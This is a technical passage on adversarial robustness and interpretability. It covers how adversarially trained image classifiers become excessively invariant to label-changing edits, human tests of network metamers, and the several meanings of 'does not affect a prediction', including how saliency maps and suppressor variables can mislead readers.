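Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with the same design and increasing radii to separate the effect of robustness from other differences between networks. Agreement with people fell as the radius grew, and even networks trained with a radius of 0.1 did worse than one without adversarial training. A network trained at 0.2 had no resistance to ordinary attacks of size 0.4, yet it missed more label changes at 0.3 and 0.4 than the standard network. The invariance therefore extended further than the robustness that training was supposed to provide. The argument from misaligned distance doesn't predict this, because it covers only images within the training radius.

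Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found the same drop with their own network. After adversarial training, its agreement with people on the hand-made digits fell from 80.0 to 57.9 percent, while its accuracy on unaltered digits fell only from 99.9 to 96.2 percent. They then added 500 relabelled digits from the automated attack to the adversarial training. The resulting network agreed with people on 71.0 percent of the hand-made digits, recovering more than half of the loss, but it was somewhat less robust to ordinary attacks, withstanding 79.0 percent of them. The labels had to come from people, because when the researchers gave the altered digits their original labels and retrained the standard network on them, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9 percent.

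### Overly robust features

A simple classifier designed by Jacobsen and colleagues shows one way a network can ignore such changes and still do well on the test set. It first turns every pixel brighter than one half white and every other pixel black. Most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so small changes rarely affect the result, and the classifier is highly robust to them. But a stroke drawn in medium grey, which a person sees easily, disappears before the network receives the image, so a 1 and a 4 can become identical.

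Tramèr and colleagues give two conditions for such a classifier to succeed. The training set must not contain similar images with different labels, because a classifier that kept its answer constant around each image would mislabel one of them. MNIST meets this condition because its digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white, so images like the altered digits hardly ever occur. The dataset must also contain an overly robust feature, which predicts the label and survives large changes to the image but doesn't determine what people see. Their example is the number of pixels brighter than one half. People write with thick and thin pens, so this number should be a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it predicts the class fairly well.

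They make the idea precise with an artificial task. A hidden variable $z$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each input has $d+2$ features:

$$x_1=\frac{z}{2},\qquad x_2=\begin{cases}+z & \text{with probability }\frac{1+1/k}{2}\\ -z & \text{otherwise}\end{cases},\qquad x_3,\dots,x_{d+2}\sim\mathcal{N}\Big(\frac{z}{\sqrt d},\,k\Big)$$

The correct label is the sign of $x_1$, and $k$ controls how well the other features predict it. Among all possible inputs $k$ is large, and with $k=100$ the second feature matches $z$ only 50.5 percent of the time. Cleaning a dataset removes unusual inputs, which corresponds to lowering $k$ to $1+\alpha$ for a small $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the match rate rises to about 95.5 percent.

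Another classifier outputs the sign of $x_2$. Since $x_2$ is always $1$ or $-1$, no change smaller than 1 can reverse its sign, so the classifier is about 95 percent accurate on the cleaned data even if an attacker can move every feature by 0.99. But a smaller change can flip the correct label. If $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=1$, lowering $x_1$ by 0.6 changes the correct label to $-1$, while the classifier still outputs $1$. For every input, an attacker with a limit of 0.99 can make the classifier's output differ from the oracle's label.

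The example also shows why adversarial training would produce this classifier. At a radius of 0.99, a classifier that uses $x_1$ fails on every input, because the training label stays the same after $x_1$ has changed sign. A classifier that uses the sign of $x_2$ is right about 95 percent of the time. At any radius below one half, $x_1$ is both accurate and robust, so using $x_2$ gives no advantage. The example therefore explains the harm from large radii on MNIST better than the harm at a radius of 0.1.

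Tramèr and colleagues also use the task to illustrate excessive sensitivity. Each feature from $x_3$ onwards is weakly correlated with the label, and a classifier that adds up thousands of them will fail if an attacker shifts each one slightly. They state that the most accurate classifier on the cleaned data has this weakness, and they add random labelling errors so that $x_1$ doesn't predict every label. This step doesn't work as written, because $x_1$ still reveals $z$ exactly. The other features therefore add no information about the label, and the best classifier can use $x_1$ alone and withstand any change smaller than one half. The claim would hold if $x_1$ were sometimes wrong. The result about $x_2$ doesn't depend on this claim.

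If we know that the label doesn't depend on $x_2$, we can randomise $x_2$ in the training data so that it doesn't help the classifier predict the label. For digits, we can similarly rotate and shift the images, since people read a slightly tilted 3 as a 3. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an attacker that first rotated and shifted each digit and then changed its pixels. These networks agreed with people more often than robust networks trained without the rotations and shifts, but those trained with large radii still agreed with people less often than a standard network. High robust accuracy also became harder to reach as the radius grew. This difficulty is a useful warning sign, because a network shouldn't be able to keep the old label on digits that people have relabelled.

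### Photographs and text

The same trade-off may affect photographs too, depending on whether label changes occur within the radii that researchers use. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255 per colour value. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, treat changes of this size as imperceptible and so assume they never alter the label. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found exceptions. Their best network withstood attacks on 73.7 percent of the 10,000 test images. They showed three members of their team and GPT-4 the 2,629 altered images that fooled it, and judged 727 of these invalid because too few of the four recognised the original class.

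For 39 percent of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same new class as the network. The benchmark counts the network's answers on these images as errors, although they match what people see. These images are not invariance-based examples, because the network did respond to the change. But to get a perfect score, a network would have to keep the old labels on them, which would make it excessively invariant. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score about 90 percent, assuming they correctly classify every altered image that the network got right. The exact figure is uncertain because there were only three human judges, all from the research team.

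The conflict between an image's training label and its appearance is easier to see when the limit on changes is doubled from the usual 8/255 to 16/255. Addepalli and colleagues show a frog that looks partly like a deer after a change of 16/255, although the target in standard adversarial training is still "frog". Doubling the training limit lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 81.1 to 64.9 percent with the most common method. Their alternative trains the network on strongly altered images with a target that blends its predictions for the original and for an altered version, so its answer may move partway towards "deer". In alternate steps, it trains the network on changes that keep the image perceptually similar, and the target is the original prediction. The method uses the network's own predictions in place of human labels, so it can't correct an invariance to changes that the network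 doesn't detect.

A similar trade-off occurs in text. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another or whether two sentences mean the same thing. Training these models to ignore small edits that preserve the label can make them more likely to miss small edits that change it.

### Final decisions and internal features

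Tramèr and colleagues call their observations orthogonal to those of Engstrom and colleagues, although the two appear to conflict. Their experiments examine the predicted class after a limited change to the image, whereas Engstrom and colleagues compared internal features and let images change by any amount. Robustness to overly large changes forces the final decision to stay the same, but the features behind that decision may still change.

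An image can be an invariance-based example even if the network represents it differently from the original. Suppose someone alters a 3 into a 5, and the network becomes less confident but still answers "3". The 5 is an invariance-based example by Tramèr and colleagues' definition. But the logits have changed, and so has the representation that determines them, so a search for an image with the same representation as the original 3 would exclude this 5.

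The two results also have a common explanation. Suppose a network's representation can change by at most $L$ for each unit of pixel distance:

$$\|R(x)-R(x')\|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

Adversarial training doesn't impose this limit directly, but it pushes the network towards a small $L$ around the training images. A small $L$ helps when images are far apart, because an image must change a lot before its representation can match that of a distant photograph. But by the same inequality, two images only a few pixels apart must have similar representations, which is a handicap when that small difference changes the meaning, such as turning a 3 into a 5.

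In photographs, robust networks respond to many small changes that people notice. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used networks to find changes of length up to 30 in photographs of animals, an average of about 0.08 per colour value. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine classes. When a robust network guided the changes, about 90 percent of the answers at length 30 differed from the original class. When the changes were aimed at a particular new class, people chose it 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. Changes guided by a standard network had almost no effect on people's answers.

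People needed changes about twice as large as robust networks did before their answers shifted by the same amount, so the networks were more sensitive than people to these changes. But the search followed the robust network's gradients, so it could not have found changes that alter the label but that the network ignores. Tramèr and colleagues' attack avoids this limitation because it builds altered digits without using any network.

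### Human tests of network metamers

Metamers test the internal features directly. In *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019) made metamers of natural images and sounds, starting from noise. If people share the network's invariances, they should recognise each metamer as the original object or word. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) extended the test to robust networks. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far more closely than the activations of random pairs matched each other, and if the network put both in the same class.

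Training with random changes of the same size didn't make metamers more recognisable the way adversarial training did, so exposure to altered images is not enough. Searching for smoother metamers of a standard network made them more recognisable, but less so than adversarial training did. Late-layer metamers of robust networks still weren't fully recognisable, even though choosing from 16 classes lets people guess correctly from a badly distorted image.

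The degree of robustness explains little of the improvement. Across 26 image networks, the more robust ones had more recognisable metamers, but the correlation of 0.73 came mostly from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier. One smoothed its activations before shrinking them, and the other began with filters modelled on the visual cortex. They were equally robust to small attacks, but people recognised the first network's metamers much more often.

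In a similar comparison by Nanda and colleagues, people matched the robust ResNet-18's metamers to the target far more often than the robust VGG-16's, although the two networks had nearly the same accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 (50.9 and 48.4 percent). People chose the target 95.5 percent of the time for a robust VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, so the weakness isn't a fixed property of the architecture. For the robust ImageNet ResNet-50, they matched 97.1 percent of metamers correctly even in a harder test with three targets that already looked alike. We therefore can't judge from a network's resistance to attack how closely its invariances match those of people.

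Feather and colleagues also found that people tended to recognise a network's metamers when other networks did too, which suggests that much of the mismatch between networks and people is specific to individual networks. The same seems to be true of robust convolutional networks, since *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* reports that images generated from late layers looked natural and were recognisable when each image had to match several of these networks at once.

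### Pushing images to the edge of an invariance

A metamer search looks for an image that reproduces the original's activations in a whole layer, so the result stays fairly close to the original at that layer. Tausani and colleagues designed their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, to find images that differ as much as possible from the original at a chosen stage of the network while the response of one class unit stays steady. A program proposes codes for an image generator and keeps those whose images best combine these two properties.

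Tausani and colleagues asked 25 people to sort the resulting images into 12 classes. For a robust ResNet-50, people did best on images made by maximising the difference in pixels, and worse on those made by maximising the difference in deeper layers. For a standard ResNet-50 the trend was reversed, and images from the late layer were the easiest to recognise. The robust network's advantage therefore shrank with depth. They conclude that this kind of adversarial training does not make high-level invariances more interpretable.

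The data from Tausani and colleagues support a weaker conclusion. People still recognised the robust network's images significantly more often at every stage, including the late layer. The decline also depended on the kind of training. The robust network in the human test was trained to withstand image changes of limited total length. When Tausani and colleagues instead used a network trained with a limit on the change to each pixel, other robust networks recognised its images equally well or better as the depth increased. They didn't report a human test of that network.

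The method also preserves less of the network's output than a metamer does. In a test on 77 class units of the robust ResNet-50, the unit's response fell by 34 percent on average when the search maximised the difference in pixels. The search did not constrain the other class units, so a different class could end up with the highest logit. An unrecognisable image from this search shows that one unit tolerates a large change, which is weaker evidence of excessive invariance than an unrecognisable metamer with the same activations throughout a layer.

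## What it means for a feature not to affect a prediction

A saliency map misleads if it highlights something that doesn't affect the prediction. But "doesn't affect the prediction" has several meanings, and an attribution can be correct under one and misleading under another. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines exactly when a feature is irrelevant in each sense. In these definitions, a feature is a single input value, such as one colour value of one pixel in an image.

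### Inputs that the function ignores

Some of the definitions concern only the function $f$ that the network computes. Let $x_j$ be one input value and $x_{-j}$ all the others. The function ignores $x_j$ everywhere if the other values alone determine the output:

$$f(x)=g(x_{-j})\quad\text{for all }x$$

The feature $x_j$ does not affect $f$ near a given image if changing $x_j$ alone leaves $f$ unchanged throughout some small neighbourhood of that image. It has no first-order effect at that image if $\partial f/\partial x_j=0$ there. If $x_j$ does not affect $f$ anywhere, then it does not affect $f$ near any image, and if it does not affect $f$ near an image, then the derivative is zero there.

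The reverse implications fail. A function can be unaffected by small changes to a feature at one point but depend on that feature elsewhere. Near $x_2=-1$, small changes to $x_2$ do not affect $f=x_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, because the ReLU stays at zero, but near $x_2=1$ they change the output by the same amount. A zero derivative also does not guarantee that small changes have no effect. The derivative of $f=x_1+x_2^2$ with respect to $x_2$ is zero at $x_2=0$, but any change to $x_2$ from there changes the output, and a step of 0.1 adds 0.01.

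In a ReLU network, each logit is linear within a region of the space of images, so if its derivative with respect to a pixel is zero at one point inside a region, it is zero throughout that region. Changing that pixel then has no effect on the logit unless the image crosses into another region. Probabilities are nonlinear even within a region, so their derivatives can be zero at a single point without being zero nearby.

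Derivatives in real networks are more often small than exactly zero, and a small derivative is weak evidence that a pixel doesn't matter. With two classes, the derivative of a probability $P$ is $P(1-P)$ times the derivative of the difference between the logits. $P(1-P)$ is 0.25 when $P$ is 50 percent and about 0.001 when $P$ is 99.9 percent, so high confidence alone can shrink every entry of the gradient 250-fold. Raskutti and colleagues made maps for ten handwritten zeros from MNIST, five that a small network classified with the highest confidence and five with the lowest. The plain gradient maps of the confident examples were almost blank. Integrated Gradients still highlighted pixels in them, because it also uses derivatives from earlier points on the path from the baseline to the image.

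Integrated Gradients can also assign zero to a feature that affects the output, because positive and negative derivatives can cancel along the path. For $f(x)=x(1-x)$ with baseline 0 and input 1, the attribution is zero, although the output rises to 0.25 halfway.

The axiom on unused inputs covers only inputs that the function ignores everywhere. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) reports that simple attempts at a local version lead to contradictions. One arises with the function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which is flat at $x=2$. A local axiom would require an attribution of zero there, but completeness with a baseline of 0 requires 1.

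### Inputs that the task does not need

Other definitions depend on the data rather than on any particular network. An input is unrelated to the label if its value alone reveals nothing about the label, so that the mutual information $I(X_j;Y)$ is zero. An input is removable if a model trained without it can do as well as a model trained with it. Let $R^*$ be the lowest average loss that a chosen family of models can reach with all the inputs, and $R^*_{-j}$ the lowest it can reach without $x_j$. The input is removable if

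$$R^*_{-j}=R^*$$

An input can be unrelated to the label on its own and still be needed to predict it. Suppose two inputs are independent coin flips, and the label is 1 exactly when they differ. Neither input alone is related to the label, which is 1 half the time whatever value that input has. A model given both inputs can always be right, but a model given only one can do no better than guess. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, argue that scoring inputs one at a time is not enough because inputs can together carry information that none of them carries alone.

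A network can also use an input that isn't needed to predict the label. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal and the label is their common value. A model can predict the label from either one alone, but the function $f=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2$ depends on both, with a derivative of one half with respect to each. The digits with coloured tags in the corner have the same redundancy. A network retrained with the digits erased would be just as accurate on images whose tags are reliable, but this doesn't show whether an existing network uses the digits.

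Whether an input can be removed also depends on the family of models. Suppose $x_1$ is spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, and the label and a second input $x_2$ both equal $x_1^2$. Then $x_2$ adds no information beyond $x_1$, but a linear model fails without it because no linear function of $x_1$ fits $x_1^2$.

### Suppressor variables

A suppressor variable is an input that is unrelated to the label but improves predictions by removing noise from another input. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a simple example from brain recordings. One channel measures the signal of interest $s$ plus a disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat, and a second channel measures only the disturbance:

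$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d,\qquad f(x)=x_1-x_2=s$$

The label is $s$, so $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ predicts it perfectly. $x_2$ contains only the disturbance, which is independent of the signal, so $x_2$ alone is unrelated to the label. But the gradient of $f$ is $(1,-1)$, so a plain gradient map gives both channels the same importance.

This attribution describes the function correctly, since the output falls by 1 if $x_2$ rises by 1 while $x_1$ stays the same. A model without $x_2$ also can't separate the signal from the disturbance. The attribution misleads only someone who takes it to mean that the second channel contains the brain signal. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who read classifier weights this way might cut in the wrong place.

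A suppressor can even have the largest weight. In another example, two classes differ only in the average of $x_1$, but the noise in $x_1$ and $x_2$ is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the suppressor, $x_2$, twice the weight of $x_1$. A classifier would get about 6.9 percent of cases wrong using $x_1$ alone, and about 1.0 percent wrong using both.

Martin and Haufe describe a medical case in which a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their simplified model, blood glucose is

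$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and $U$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen percent of patients have diabetes, whatever they eat. Consider a glucose reading of 130. After a breakfast with $C=20$, the probability of diabetes is about 99 percent, because the meal can't account for the reading. After one with $C=100$ it is below 0.1 percent. A good model must therefore lower its estimate as $C$ rises, and a negative attribution to $C$ describes that model correctly. It would be absurd to conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

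Researchers disagree about which of these meanings an attribution should follow. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on a model's decision from its statistical relation to the target, and argues that a feature without that relation should not count as important. Most common methods fail this standard. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the attributions for a two-input problem with correlated noise. The gradient and Integrated Gradients both gave the suppressor a non-zero score. So did LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs around one input, and SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature to different combinations of the others.

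The remedy that Haufe and colleagues propose for linear models is to replace each weight with the covariance between the input and the model's output. In the heartbeat example this gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,f)=\mathrm{Var}(s),\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(x_2,f)=\mathrm{Cov}(d,s)=0$$

so the suppressor receives zero. The new score shows which channels vary with the prediction, but no longer how the function computes it. Someone who wanted to know what would happen if the second sensor broke would need the original weights.

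Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, questioned how often the problem matters. They added artificial signals to some of the 38 channels recorded from electrodes in one patient's brain, then trained linear classifiers to detect them. Channels without a signal ranked misleadingly high only when the signals were weak, and they rarely reached the top ten. This suggests large weights are often a reasonable guide to where a strong signal is. The ambiguity remains, though, because the researchers also found it hard to tell whether the signals in a real dataset are strong enough.

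Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the application. They compared two versions of the Shapley values that SHAP is based on, and found that one worked better in credit scoring and the other in biological discovery. This seems the most sensible position, because a bank that wants to know what its model does with an applicant's income needs a description of the function, while a biologist looking for genes related to a disease needs inputs that carry information about it.

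Deleting an input and measuring the loss of accuracy can't settle the disagreement, because it only shows that the model needs the input, which nobody disputes. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) points out that deleting a suppressor makes predictions worse, so a deletion test would confirm its high score.

### Single pixels and patterns

Haufe and colleagues define a feature as one dimension of the input, but the possible suppressors they name in photographs, which are lighting, weather and objects that hide others, each involve many dimensions. Dimmer light, for example, changes thousands of pixels together. In everyday speech, a feature of a picture is a shape, a texture or the identity of an object, each of which is also a joint pattern over many pixels.

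In the heartbeat example, the heartbeat doesn't affect the prediction, but the second channel, $x_2$, does. If the heartbeat disturbance $d$ rises by 1, both channels rise by 1 and $x_1-x_2$ stays the same. The non-zero weight on $x_2$ cancels the disturbance.

The same thing happens in nonlinear models. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, combine two independent signals and a disturbance into three inputs:

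$$x_1=s_1+d,\qquad x_2=s_2-d,\qquad x_3=d$$

The label is the sign of $s_1s_2$, which a classifier can recover from $f(x)=(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$. At $s_1=1$, $s_2=2$ and $d=0$, the gradient of $f$ is $(2,1,-1)$, so changing any one input alone changes $f$. Raising the disturbance $d$ moves the inputs together in the direction $(1,-1,1)$, and their effects sum to $2-1-1=0$. Gjølbye and colleagues treat the score for $x_3$ as a false positive because $x_3$ is unrelated to the label. But the score correctly describes the function, and without $x_3$ the classifier would respond to the disturbance.

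In both examples the disturbance is perpendicular to the gradient, so the effects of the individual input changes cancel. Large derivatives at an object's pixels therefore don't show that the network's output changes when the whole object changes.

A set of pixels can affect a prediction even when no single pixel in it does. For example, the function $f=\min(1,\,x_1+x_2)$ equals 1 at $x_1=x_2=1$, and both of its derivatives there are zero. Setting either pixel to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0. A network that recognises a shape from any of several parts could behave like this, keeping its prediction when any one pixel is removed but changing it when the whole shape is removed.

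A pattern of pixels can be related to the label even when no single pixel is. Suppose each image contains either a T or an L made of four squares, placed at random, and any part of the shape that crosses one edge of the image reappears at the opposite edge. Every pixel is then bright equally often in both classes, so no single pixel is related to the label, although the shape determines it completely. If we required each important pixel to be related to the label, we would rule out every pixel in these images. Suppressor pixels are easier to identify when objects stay in place. In the benchmark that *EXACT* (2024) describes, a suppressor is a background pixel whose noise correlates with the noise on an object's pixel. This correlation arises because the designers smoothed the noise across the image.

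An excessively invariant network fails to respond to a pattern that determines the label. For example, its logits may stay the same when a fireboat replaces a gazelle in the image. The replacement changes many thousands of pixels together, so the logits can stay the same even if the derivative is nonzero at every pixel. With a suppressor, the function instead responds to an input that is unrelated to the label, so evidence that saliency maps highlight suppressors is not evidence that they highlight patterns the network ignores.

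Even a gradient of zero at every pixel wouldn't show that a network ignores an object. It would mean that adding any pattern to that image has no first-order effect on the output, but replacing a gazelle with a fireboat is a large change, and the output can vary anywhere between the two images.

| Meaning of "does not affect the prediction" | Question | Does a zero gradient at one image settle it? |
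|---|---|---|
| The function ignores the input everywhere | Could this input ever change the output? | No, the derivative must be zero at every possible image |
| The function ignores the input near one image | Can a small change to this input alter the output here? | Not in general, but yes for a ReLU network's logits inside a linear region |
| The function ignores the input to first order | Is the output's rate of change zero here? | Yes, by definition |
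| The input is unrelated to the label | Does this input alone carry information about the correct answer? | No, this depends on the data |
| The input is removable | Could a model trained without this input do as well? | No, this depends on the data and the family of models |
| The function ignores a pattern | Does the output stay the same when a shape, texture or object changes? | No, it rules out only a first-order effect |

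## How a saliency map can highlight content the classifier ignores

A network can respond to every pixel of an object and still give the same output when a different object takes its place. This is the basis of an objection to gradient-based explanations, which has three premises:

1. Some large changes to an image's content leave the classifier's output unchanged.
2. The pixels that carry such a change have non-zero gradients.
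3. People who see a bright region in a saliency map take it to mean that the content there matters to the prediction.

If all three premises are true, a saliency map can lead people to think that content affects the prediction when it doesn't. Each premise is true in some form, but together they support a narrower conclusion than this.

### Two pixels with a fixed contrast

Consider a picture with two pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a classifier with a single output:

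$$f(x)=3(x_1-x_2)$$

The classifier outputs 1.8 for the picture $(0.8, 0.2)$. Suppose the correct label is "day" when the average brightness is above 0.55 and "night" otherwise. This picture has an average of 0.5, so it shows night. Raising both pixels by 0.1 gives $(0.9, 0.3)$, which has an average of 0.6 and shows day, but the output is still 1.8. The classifier responds only to the contrast between the pixels, so it is excessively invariant to their shared brightness.

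The gradient is $(3,-3)$ for every picture. A plain gradient map shows absolute values, so both pixels look equally important, and a reader could easily conclude that the brightness of the patch determines the output. Other methods give different scores:

| Method | Scores at (0.8, 0.2) | Scores at (0.9, 0.3) | Sum in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (2.4, −0.6) | (2.7, −0.9) | 1.8 |
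| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (2.4, −0.6) | (2.7, −0.9) | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0.6, 0) | (0.6, −0.6) | (0.9, −0.9) | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0.5, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.9) | (1.2, 0.6) | 1.8 |

All of these scores change when the picture gets brighter, although the output does not. *Robust Explainability* (2021) requires that attributions not respond to input changes the network is invariant to, such as a constant shift. Gradient times input fails this requirement, but its scores are still correct for what the method measures. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) explains that it measures each input's contribution relative to an implicit baseline of zero. Brightening the picture moves both pixels further from zero, so their scores change. The requirement is also too strict for some invariances. If a gazelle moves to the left and the network's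 output stays the same, the bright region of the saliency map should move with the gazelle.

The baseline $(0.6, 0)$ has an output of 1.8, so it is a metamer of the picture for this classifier. By completeness, the scores sum to zero, but neither score is zero. If the baseline were a photograph of a gazelle and the input were its fireboat metamer, the scores would also sum to zero for every logit, but the map could still be bright wherever the two images differ.

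With a mid-grey baseline, the map of $(0.8, 0.2)$ is evenly bright, so it looks just like the change the classifier ignores. Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026) give nearly the same example in *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*. For $f=x_1-x_2$ at $(1,-1)$, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero returns $(1,1)$, and moving the input in that direction never changes the output. They accept that each score is correct for its own coordinate, but argue that a scientist who wants to influence a forecast needs a pattern that changes the output when added as a whole, such as the signed gradient $(1,-1)$.

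Switching to another attribution method doesn't solve the problem if that method satisfies the usual axioms. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider methods that satisfy completeness, give zero to unused inputs, and are linear, meaning the scores for a sum of functions are the sums of the separate scores. They prove that for a linear function, any such method must return the gradient times the difference from the baseline. In the two-pixel example, the scores must be $3(x_1-x'_1)$ and $-3(x_2-x'_2)$, so a pixel gets zero only if it equals its baseline value. For a curved function, the scores can differ from this product by an amount that depends on how strongly the function curves.

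### Ignoring one change and ignoring the content

The metamers of Jacobsen and colleagues show that the first premise holds exactly for logits, and the paths of Balasubramanian and colleagues show that it holds approximately for the confidence in one class. But these results concern particular replacements, while the conclusion is about content in general.

In the two-pixel classifier, brightening both pixels equally leaves the output at 1.8, but turning both black lowers it to 0, and swapping them lowers it to −1.8. The output therefore depends on the pixels, though not on their shared brightness. Similarly, a network that gives the same logits to a gazelle and a specially constructed fireboat may well change its answer if someone paints the gazelle grey. The matching logits show only that the network doesn't respond to the difference between these two images, not that it ignores the gazelle.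 A saliency map that highlights the gazelle doesn't reveal this lack of response.

The ordinary network that Shen and colleagues trained on textured digits came closer to ignoring an object altogether. It nearly always classified images by texture, so replacing the digit rarely changed the predicted class. A map that highlighted the digit's strokes would mislead readers more seriously for this network than in the gazelle example.

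The first two premises must also concern the same output. When Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits, robust networks often still predicted the old class, but their logits may have changed. If a map explains a logit that the alteration changed, the altered pixels did affect what the map explains. A reader who knows only that the predicted class stayed the same might wrongly call the map misleading.

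Readers of a saliency map often can't tell which output it explains. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers don't agree on what saliency maps are for, and that people may misread a map that doesn't come with a specific question. In one example, the map for a photograph of a husky highlights the texture of the fur. The texture may help to distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the network classifies the image as a dog and not a cat.

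### From pixels to patterns

The second premise doesn't follow from the first. An output can stay the same because the changed pixels have zero derivatives all the way from one image to the other, and then a gradient map is correctly dark at those pixels. The objection requires the pixels to have non-zero derivatives and their effects to cancel.

In an image with many pixels, the effects of individual pixel changes can easily cancel. In 150,528 dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so a change in a random direction typically has about $1/\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 1/388$ of the first-order effect of an equally long change along the gradient. This is only a rough guide, because differences between photographs are not random directions, but it shows that a pattern can have very little effect even if every pixel in it has a substantial derivative.

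The plain gradient map hides this cancellation because it discards the signs. Compare the two-pixel classifier with another one:

$$f(x)=3(x_1-x_2),\qquad g(x)=3(x_1+x_2)$$

The gradients of $f$ and $g$ are $(3,-3)$ and $(3,3)$, so their plain maps, which use absolute values, are identical. Raising both pixels by 0.1 adds 0.6 to $g$ but doesn't change $f$, so the map doesn't show which classifier responds to brightness. Ancona and colleagues left the plain map out of their comparison of methods because absolute values can't separate positive from negative evidence.

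Keeping the signs solves the problem for two pixels. A reader can multiply each derivative by the proposed change and add the results, which gives $3\times0.1-3\times0.1=0$ for $f$. No one can do this by eye for a photograph, because the reader would have to add up thousands of red and blue specks and know exactly how each pixel changes when one object replaces another.

A saliency map misleads only if the ignored pattern's pixels are also bright in the map compared with the rest of the image. Invariance doesn't guarantee this, since the largest derivatives could lie elsewhere. The objection therefore proves that a map can highlight ignored content, but only experiments can show how often this happens. One such experiment uses BlockMNIST, a dataset in which researchers know which part of each image is irrelevant to the label.

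The objection does not hold for pixels that the function never uses. If we add a third pixel without changing $f$, the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients all give that pixel exactly zero, but Grad-CAM can give it a nonzero value.

Every statement about a single pixel in the example is also true. Raising $x_1$ alone by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3, as its derivative of 3 implies. Turning $x_1$ black lowers the output by 2.4, and turning $x_2$ black raises it by 0.6, which are the effects that gradient times input assigns to them. The error occurs when a reader infers that, because each of these pixels affects the output, the brightness of the patch does too.

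### Small changes and replaced objects

There is a second gap between a gradient and a claim about content. Even if a reader added up the signed derivatives correctly, the total would only describe a very small change, whereas replacing an object is a large one. The exact effect of replacing image $x$ with image $x^*$ is

$$f(x^*)-f(x)=\int_0^1\nabla f\big(x+t(x^*-x)\big)\cdot(x^*-x)\,dt$$

This formula uses the gradient at every image on the straight line between the two, while a gradient map contains only the first, at $t=0$.

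The line is long, since the unrelated photographs in the level set experiments started a total distance of about 150 apart, about 50 times the length of a change that can fool a standard ResNet-50 on nearly any image. The linear approximation at the original photograph therefore gives very little information about the classifier's output at the other end.

This gap can produce an invariance without any cancellation between pixels. For example, the function $f(x)=x(1-x)$ has only one input. At $x=0.1$ the output is 0.09 and the slope is 0.8, so a small increase in $x$ raises the output. But increasing $x$ to 0.9 brings the output back to 0.09, so a large change to an input with a large derivative can leave the output unchanged.

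The opposite error occurs when a function has saturated, or levelled off. For example, $\min(x,1)$, which equals $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, is flat at $x=2$. A gradient map is dark there, although setting the input to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Saturation can also make unimportant inputs look important, because software usually rescales a map so that its largest value appears brightest. Consider

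$$f(x)=\min(x_1,1)+0.01\,x_2\quad\text{at}\quad(2,\,0.5)$$

The gradient is $(0, 0.01)$, so the rescaled map shows the first input as black and the second at full brightness. Yet removing the first input lowers the output by 1, while removing the second lowers it by only 0.005, which is 200 times less. The map therefore ranks the inputs in the wrong order for anyone who wants to know what the prediction depends on. Sundararajan and colleagues observe this problem in practice. They argue that flat regions cause gradients to focus on irrelevant features, and give the map of a fireboat photograph as an example.

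Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero avoids the dark map by giving $\min(x,1)$ a score of 1 at $x=2$, even though moving $x$ to 1.9 or 2.1 has no effect on the output. The function $x/2$ gets the same score at $x=2$, and its output responds to every change in $x$, so a reader can't tell from the score alone whether small changes in $x$ affect the output.

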